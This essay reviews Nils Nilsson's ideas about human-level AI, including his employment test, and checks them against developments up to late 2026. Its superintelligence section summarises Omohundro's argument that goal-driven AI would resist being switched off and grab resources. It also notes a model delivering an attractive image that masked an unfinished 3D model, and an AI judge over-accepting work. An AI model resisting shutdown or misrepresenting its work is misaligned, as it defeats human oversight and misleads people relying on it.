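The question about jobs came from Nilsson's 2005 paper, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it can't tell it from a human. Under his employment test, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

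Nilsson meant jobs of every kind. *Robo Habilis*, a Foresight Institute blog post, reproduces the paper's sample of jobs from an American government list. It includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He would reply, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

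Programs could pass the test without employers replacing anyone. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Nilsson first wrote that programs must perform the jobs, then relaxed this to being able to automate them, partly because many current jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested developing the test by listing economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's license. It admitted that this would be a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

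Unlike the Turing test, the employment test can show partial progress, and it is much harder to pass by trickery. But the result depends on whether one counts jobs or workers. If machines can do 300 of 1,500 listed jobs, and those 300 employ 40 percent of all workers, progress is 20 percent by jobs and 40 percent by workers. A reader of Kruel's interview also noticed that the number of people in a job changes as machines take it over. If machines replace a million cashiers, a count based on current employment would no longer include the work those cashiers did. A fixed list avoids this problem but slowly goes out of date.

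### Whether to aim for human-level AI

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers in Florida, thought human-level AI was the wrong goal. Programs already outperformed people in many areas, so matching people could be too modest an aim. They argued that AI need not imitate humans, just as airplanes fly without imitating birds. They also wrote that "there is no shortage of humans" and that people already know how to produce more.

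Nilsson replied that employers would feel a "strong and irresistible urge" to automate whatever they now pay people to do, however many people there were, and that scientists would go on modeling the brain. That is a good reason to expect the work to continue, but it does not show that the work is a good idea, which was at least part of what Hayes and Ford were disputing. Their comparison with airplanes does little to weaken the employment test, because the test does not depend on how a machine does a job; an airplane would pass an employment test for birds if the job were carrying things through the air.

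Nilsson had been trying for years to bring the field back to the goal of human-level AI. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he claimed that AI was starting to move from specialized programs to programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use the specialized ones as tools. This shift was slow to come, and in his 2008 lecture he told students that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked why.

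Nilsson believed that the wish to be respectable had helped push researchers toward weak AI. When he interviewed at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that neural networks were "premature" and that working on them could damage his reputation. Decades later he heard colleagues say that people used to criticize AI for its "flossiness", and that the field had since made solid progress and should not risk its good name. Sponsors also played a part. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, they would ask him what exactly the robot was going to do. Nilsson thought the aims of weak AI were worthy, but that building something with the abilities of the human brain would be a tremendous achievement and "well worth the risk", by which he meant mostly the risk to reputations.

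### How to get there

Nilsson thought researchers should approach human-level AI in stages. He took the idea from a 1961 paper by Minsky, who argued that a learning system can't handle very hard problems without first working through a series of easier ones. The system must be able to solve the first problem with the abilities it starts with, and each later one with fairly simple combinations of methods it has already learned. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to give the machine advanced abilities at the outset or to search as widely as evolution had. Nilsson thought the field had tried both and produced useful tools but no human-level AI.

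Alan Turing had suggested something similar in 1950. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered a list of what such a child would need:

- the ability of a two-year-old to recognize objects
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Nilsson considered these important and perhaps necessary steps, and expected them to be very hard.

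In 1996, Nilsson had set a challenge to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. He saw a start on this in the work of Andrew Ng's group at Stanford. The group trained a robot called STAIR on thousands of computer-generated pictures of mugs, staplers and other objects, each labeled with the right place to grasp the object. The robot could then pick up objects it had never seen, such as keys and rolls of duct tape, 87.8 percent of the time.

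Other groups wanted programs to learn by reading. TextRunner, a University of Washington program, turned sentences on the web into simple facts, such as who founded eBay, and had collected hundreds of millions of them. Learning by reading might avoid the need to type in common sense by hand, as Lenat was doing with Cyc. But a program needs a good deal of common sense to understand what it reads, so it was unclear how such a program would get started.

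A third approach was to copy the brain. In 2007 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM used a supercomputer to simulate a network on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and 448 billion connections, in close to real time. Other researchers had built more abstract models of the cortex that learned to recognize images. Nilsson knew of no attempt to use these models beyond perception, and wondered whether such a model could control a robot. He was still hopeful about this work a few years later, when he told Kruel that Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins were "on the right track" in modeling how the cortex learns.

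Nilsson did not predict which approach to AI would succeed. He doubted that any overarching theory would emerge, and wanted researchers to keep pursuing many methods, including old ones that might work better with newer technology. He compared the quest to "heuristic search for a goal that we'll recognize when we achieve it". The comparison also helps explain why he would not give a date. His own A* search algorithm uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and nobody had a reliable estimate for human-level AI.

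### Jobs and dependence

Nilsson expected some effects to appear well before human-level AI did. People already relied on trading programs, weather models and the internet, and fewer and fewer understood how these worked. Nilsson called this a "precarious position" because people had to trust the machines anyway.

Nilsson also expected machines to take over more and more jobs. He thought total output would probably rise, but people who lost their jobs would have to find other work or go without, and society would need to give everyone a just share of the wealth. He had been writing about this since at least 1984, and his list of publications includes a 2015 article on automation and jobs subtitled "This Time Is Different".

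Nilsson relied on Robin Hanson for the economics. Hanson imagined human work as a landscape surrounded by sea. Tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, are on the high ground, and tasks that machines do best are under the water. The water rises as machines become cheaper or smarter. People lose the flooded tasks, but their remaining work can become more valuable because machines do the tasks that go with it more cheaply. If the sea covers everything, wages could fall below what most people need to live on, but Hanson thought even a small part of the new wealth would let them live comfortably.

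The Foresight Institute was more optimistic about wages. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. The institute therefore recommended building robots with strengths unlike ours. The law is correct, but it guarantees only that people are better off with trade than without it, and their wages could still be too low to live on. In Hanson's scenario, people end up comfortable only if they own some of the machines or receive part of the proceeds, and Nilsson left open how society would arrange this.

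### Superintelligence and human values

Some writers believed that human-level AI would quickly lead to something much smarter. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted a superintelligence by 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected runaway self-improvement by 2045. Nilsson found some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" but left readers to judge the general idea.

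Jacob Schwartz, who cut DARPA's AI budget in the late 1980s, wrote in 1987 that if artificial intelligence was possible at all, superintelligence might follow swiftly. He feared that dictators, small oligarchies or predatory nations could use robot armies and police to hold power without the cooperation of many people. He also worried that society might collapse into pure hedonism once machines left people with no reason to work or strive.

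Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, was more concerned about the machines' own goals. A system that pursues almost any goal effectively will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody programs it to, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off and can usually achieve more with more resources. Omohundro wanted designers to build in human values, such as compassion and respect for rights, from the beginning. Nilsson thought the concerns were valid but said people would first have to agree on what human values are, which would be hard when disagreements about values often lead to wars.

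That difficulty is real, but it does not address much of Omohundro's point. People who disagree about religion or property mostly agree that a machine should not kill them to avoid being switched off. They would still need a way to give a machine that value and check that it had worked, which Nilsson does not discuss.

Nilsson thought the "real danger" lay in using machines for a task before they were competent to do it, and the brittle expert systems of the 1980s gave him good grounds for this worry. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, had argued that people should not hand certain tasks, such as those of a judge or psychiatrist, to computers even if computers could do them. Nilsson asked why not, if machines could really judge with human compassion and wisdom. But competence would not remove the dangers that Schwartz and Omohundro described, and might make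 them worse.

### How AI safety writers read him

An early LessWrong post, *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, used the book to gauge how much academic researchers cared about unfriendly AI, meaning powerful AI whose goals conflict with ours. The post found a mention of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the subject, but nothing about friendliness, even under another name. The Omohundro passage is in fact about friendliness, but it is one paragraph in a very long book, and Nilsson gives more space to musical composition and machine consciousness in the pages that follow.

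In Kruel's interview, Nilsson also called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and thought people should be more aware of the risks. He said work on making AI safe should begin immediately with a little more money, and receive "vastly" more as general AI came closer. Yet he put the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 percent. He was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons and about global warming.

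Several readers found this estimate hard to reconcile with his other answers. Nilsson had also given a 90 percent chance that a human-level AI would improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within five years, and a 50 percent chance that it would do so within days. One commenter defended him by pointing out that he had defined human-level AI by jobs, and that a machine built to fill orders for paperclips has no reason to make as many paperclips as possible. This defense is reassuring about the first machines to pass his test, but less so about a system that has rewritten itself into something far more capable. Nilsson gave no argument for the 0.01 percent, so it is hard to know how much thought he put into it.

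Safety writers made more use of Nilsson's definition and dates. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, leaned toward the employment test as its working definition of general AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, Nick Bostrom uses Nilsson as an example in a passage on expert opinion. He mentions Nilsson's long career and his history of the field, then gives the dates 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the interview. Many more people have probably seen the dates there than in Kruel's post, usually without Nilsson's remark that his answers might be hasty.

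## How the expectations fared, 2009 to December 2026

### The experts of 1973

Nilsson's last chapter opens with a survey that is easy to check because it names products and dates. In this Delphi survey, engineers at SRI led by Oscar Firschein asked AI experts when certain products would exist, showed them the median and range of the group's answers, and let them revise their own until the results settled. The table gives the median dates and the current status of each product.

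| Product | Prototype | Commercial product | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic medical diagnostician | 1976 | 1980 | AI models suggest diagnoses but do not replace doctors |
| Robot servant for all household tasks | 2000 | 2010 | Nobody sells one |
| Voice-operated typewriter | 1985 | 1992 | A standard feature of phones and computers |
| Automatic high-quality translator | 1987 | 1995 | In everyday use, often free |
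| Robot chauffeur for city streets and country highways | 1992 | 2000 | Robotaxis carry passengers in some cities |

In 2009 Nilsson thought the servant and the chauffeur were "quite a ways off", and that the other forecasts were "perhaps only somewhat too optimistic". The second judgment is fair for the typewriter, since Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which could take dictation at a normal speaking pace, went on sale in 1997, five years after the experts' date. It is generous for the diagnostician. MYCIN arguably met the date for a prototype, but it covered only infections, and in 2009 nobody could buy a program that diagnosed patients in general. AI is still far from mastering medicine. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, scored 63.4 percent on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks, according to OpenAI's 2026 launch page.

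Nilsson had good reason to be careful about the chauffeur. In March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course for a $1 million DARPA prize. The best got 7.4 miles before it left the course and the rubber on its front wheels caught fire. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the next year, the fastest of them, Stanford's Stanley, in just under seven hours, but driving in a city is much harder. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, twenty years after the date experts had given for a commercial version. By September 2026 Uber was warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", as The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reported. Robotaxis still run only in areas their operators have chosen, so the expectation of a chauffeur for any street or highway has been only partly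 met.

The experts predicted the order in which the products would arrive better than they predicted the dates. Apart from the diagnostician, the products arrived in the order they expected, and the one they put last has not yet arrived.

### Chess and Go

Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion came true thirty years late. On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov perhaps three. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, called the match a show and offered to bet $10,000 that the machine would lose to Boris Gulko, who was not among the top fifty players. IBM dismantled Deep Blue, so that match was never played. But in 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat a later world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, with two wins and four draws.

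IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, because it relied on computing power and did not imitate human thought. Nilsson disagreed, because Deep Blue used heuristic search, one of the field's founding techniques. McCarthy thought Deep Blue's need for millions of times as much computation as a human player showed how little researchers understood. The match counted against the idea that a chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

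Go seemed to need more than the kind of search that worked in chess, because a player has far too many moves to search, nearly 361 early in the game. Nilsson wrote that the strategies of human players were "still unknown to AI researchers". The best programs of 2009 used Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the value of a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. In 2008 one of them, MoGo Titan, running on a Dutch supercomputer, beat a professional, but only with a nine-stone handicap.

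Eight years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one with no handicap. AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo search, but neural networks guided it. One network picked out promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the board, and another estimated who was winning. The networks learned from records of expert games and then from AlphaGo's games against itself. DeepMind's researchers never had to work out the human strategies that Nilsson said were unknown, or write them as rules.

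### Mathematics

Nilsson described a similar problem in mathematics. Theorem-proving programs quickly ran out of memory for their intermediate results, but mathematicians somehow found proofs. He supposed that mathematicians would credit their intuition, judgment and experience, and wrote that it had "proven difficult" to give these to computers.

In 2026 AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Two of these results, which OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, concern the gaps between prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but mathematicians believe there are infinitely many pairs only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13. For more than a decade, they could prove only that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped prove a bound of 186. The second result concerns unusually large gaps.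 Astra improved a term in the bound on their size that nobody had been able to improve for more than 80 years.

There are far too many possible steps for a model to try them all, so it must have some way to pick out the promising ones, which the old theorem provers lacked. Whether this counts as intuition is debatable.

### The Turing test

Nilsson also mentions a $20,000 bet that Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made against Ray Kurzweil in 2002. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three real people.

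The best-known recent experiment used a much shorter test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had two groups, students and paid online participants, chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. A perfect imitation would have scored about 50 percent. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 percent with the same instructions, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, scored 23 percent.

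ELIZA's score suggests that five minutes is too short for a searching test, and the experiment does not settle the bet. Two hours with a suspicious judge would give a program many more chances to contradict itself or show more knowledge than a person would have. Still, GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and Kurzweil looks more likely to win. The main obstacle may be that companies usually train their models to disclose that they are AI, so somebody would have to prepare one specially for the contest.

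### Paid work

Nobody has run Nilsson's employment test across all human jobs, but two benchmarks cover part of the ground.

The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do on the website Upwork, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which describes the method, the 240 projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects at the launch in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the July figure as 16.1 percent.)

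Part of this rise came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticize its work. But 15.8 percent is probably too low a figure for December 2026, because newer models have come out. On AutomationBench, another test of professional tasks, OpenAI reports 17.4 percent for Fable 5 and 41.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

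Scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark, are much higher. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals about seven hours each on average. *GDPval* (2025) puts the combined earnings of people in these occupations at $3 trillion a year. An expert ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model did at least as well as the professional 47.6 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

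The Remote Labor Index is harder than GDPval, probably more because of the kind of work involved than because of its length. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while many Remote Labor Index projects involve images, video and 3D models. Brand and Burnham suggested that the Remote Labor Index was harder partly because its projects take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety's July results showed that agents were no less likely to succeed on long projects than on short ones. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game.

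Both benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work. The agent gets complete instructions and delivers the result without having to consult colleagues or adapt to a client who changes their mind. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service and tutoring, and GDPval uses only occupations that are mainly digital. Neither includes physical labor, so the roofer's helpers and dishwashers on Nilsson's list do not appear. Brand and Burnham think even very high scores would mean that people spend more of their time delegating tasks and checking the results, not that AI could replace them in whole jobs.

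Checking the work can be difficult too. Asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. Automated grading could easily make machines look closer to passing the employment test than they are.

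Clients still hire people. *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, but the finding is consistent with the modest scores on whole projects.

### The method that won

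The system that picks AlphaGo's moves, the programs that pass for people and the agents that do freelance work all depend on large neural networks. In the 1960s, Nilsson's group at SRI could adjust the connection strengths, or weights, in one layer of a network but did not know how to train several layers together. Nilsson remembered the group's leader, Charles Rosen, trying scheme after scheme by hand on yellow pads, without success.

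Backpropagation was the solution that caught on in the mid-1980s. When the network gives a wrong answer, the program uses calculus to work out how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and tries another example. Early networks had units that switched abruptly between 0 and 1, which calculus can't handle, so David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced them with units whose output changed smoothly.

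Nilsson explains all this well, but nothing in his book suggests that the method would take over the field. His closing list of AI's main accomplishments includes "neural networks" as one of thirteen ways of representing information, between grammars and decision trees. Backpropagation is listed among the processes, along with A*, STRIPS and many others.

This was a reasonable ranking in 2009, because one of the book's main examples favored hand-designed routines over a neural network. ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon, learned to steer a van by watching a human driver. It stayed close to the middle of a short test road at 5 miles per hour. The university later switched to hand-designed image-processing routines, which in 1995 steered a car for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego.

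Nilsson was more interested in the new models of the brain's cortex, and asked whether they could go beyond perception and learn to understand, reason, plan and choose actions. Large networks now do all of these to some extent, though today's language models are not models of the cortex. His advice not to give up on old methods was right about neural networks, but it deserves little credit as a forecast because it covered every old method.

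A better clue was Nilsson's passing remark that larger versions of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English aloud, generally did better. NETtalk had 18,629 weights, and after training on about a thousand words it pronounced new text with 78 percent accuracy. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, about nine million times as many.

### Reading the world's libraries

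Jacob Schwartz came closer to describing what happened. In his 1987 essay on the limits of AI, he argued that the basic obstacle was the need to program computers in detail. If researchers could overcome it, he wrote, computers could take in "all the world's libraries" and use what they learned "with superhuman effectiveness". He doubted they would, because programs had to find organized structures in disorganized information, and every large-scale attempt at this had run into the combinatorial explosion.

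Training a network to predict text avoids much of this problem. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, 0.01 gives about 4.6, and 1 gives zero. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller, and the process repeats for trillions of tokens.

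Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answers. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Bar-Hillel's box in the pen is likely to appear near words about toddlers and toys, so a network will make smaller errors if its weights reflect the difference between playpens and writing pens. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a computer's check.

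This avoids the explosion because the program uses calculus to find a direction for changing all the weights at once, instead of trying every possible set. The work in each step grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. The result is close to what Schwartz imagined, though the superhuman effectiveness is patchy. Models can prove theorems about prime numbers, but when the Center for AI Safety looked closely at a ring that Fable 5 had designed, the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional.

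### What people do without thinking

In 1981 Nilsson asked several leading computer scientists what they thought of AI. Donald Knuth, a colleague at Stanford, replied that it had succeeded at "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but not at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". The first claim was greatly exaggerated then, when programs could not beat a chess champion or do most of what mathematicians did, but it is much closer to the truth now.

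The second half has held up less evenly. Neural networks have become very good at recognizing faces and understanding speech, which people do without thinking, but they are still poor at housework. Part of the reason is that people have written down much more of what they think than of what their hands do. The web has millions of recipes, but hardly any record of how hard to grip a wet glass. The Stanford group trained STAIR on computer-generated pictures because real ones would have taken more work to collect and label.

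Driving is physical too, but a car has only a few controls and mainly has to avoid touching things. A household servant has to touch almost everything, in homes that are all different, and it has to be very reliable. If each attempt is independent, a robot with STAIR's success rate of 87.8 percent would get through a dishwasher load of twenty items without a failure only about 7 percent of the time. At 99 percent per item, it would still fail at least once in nearly one load out of five.
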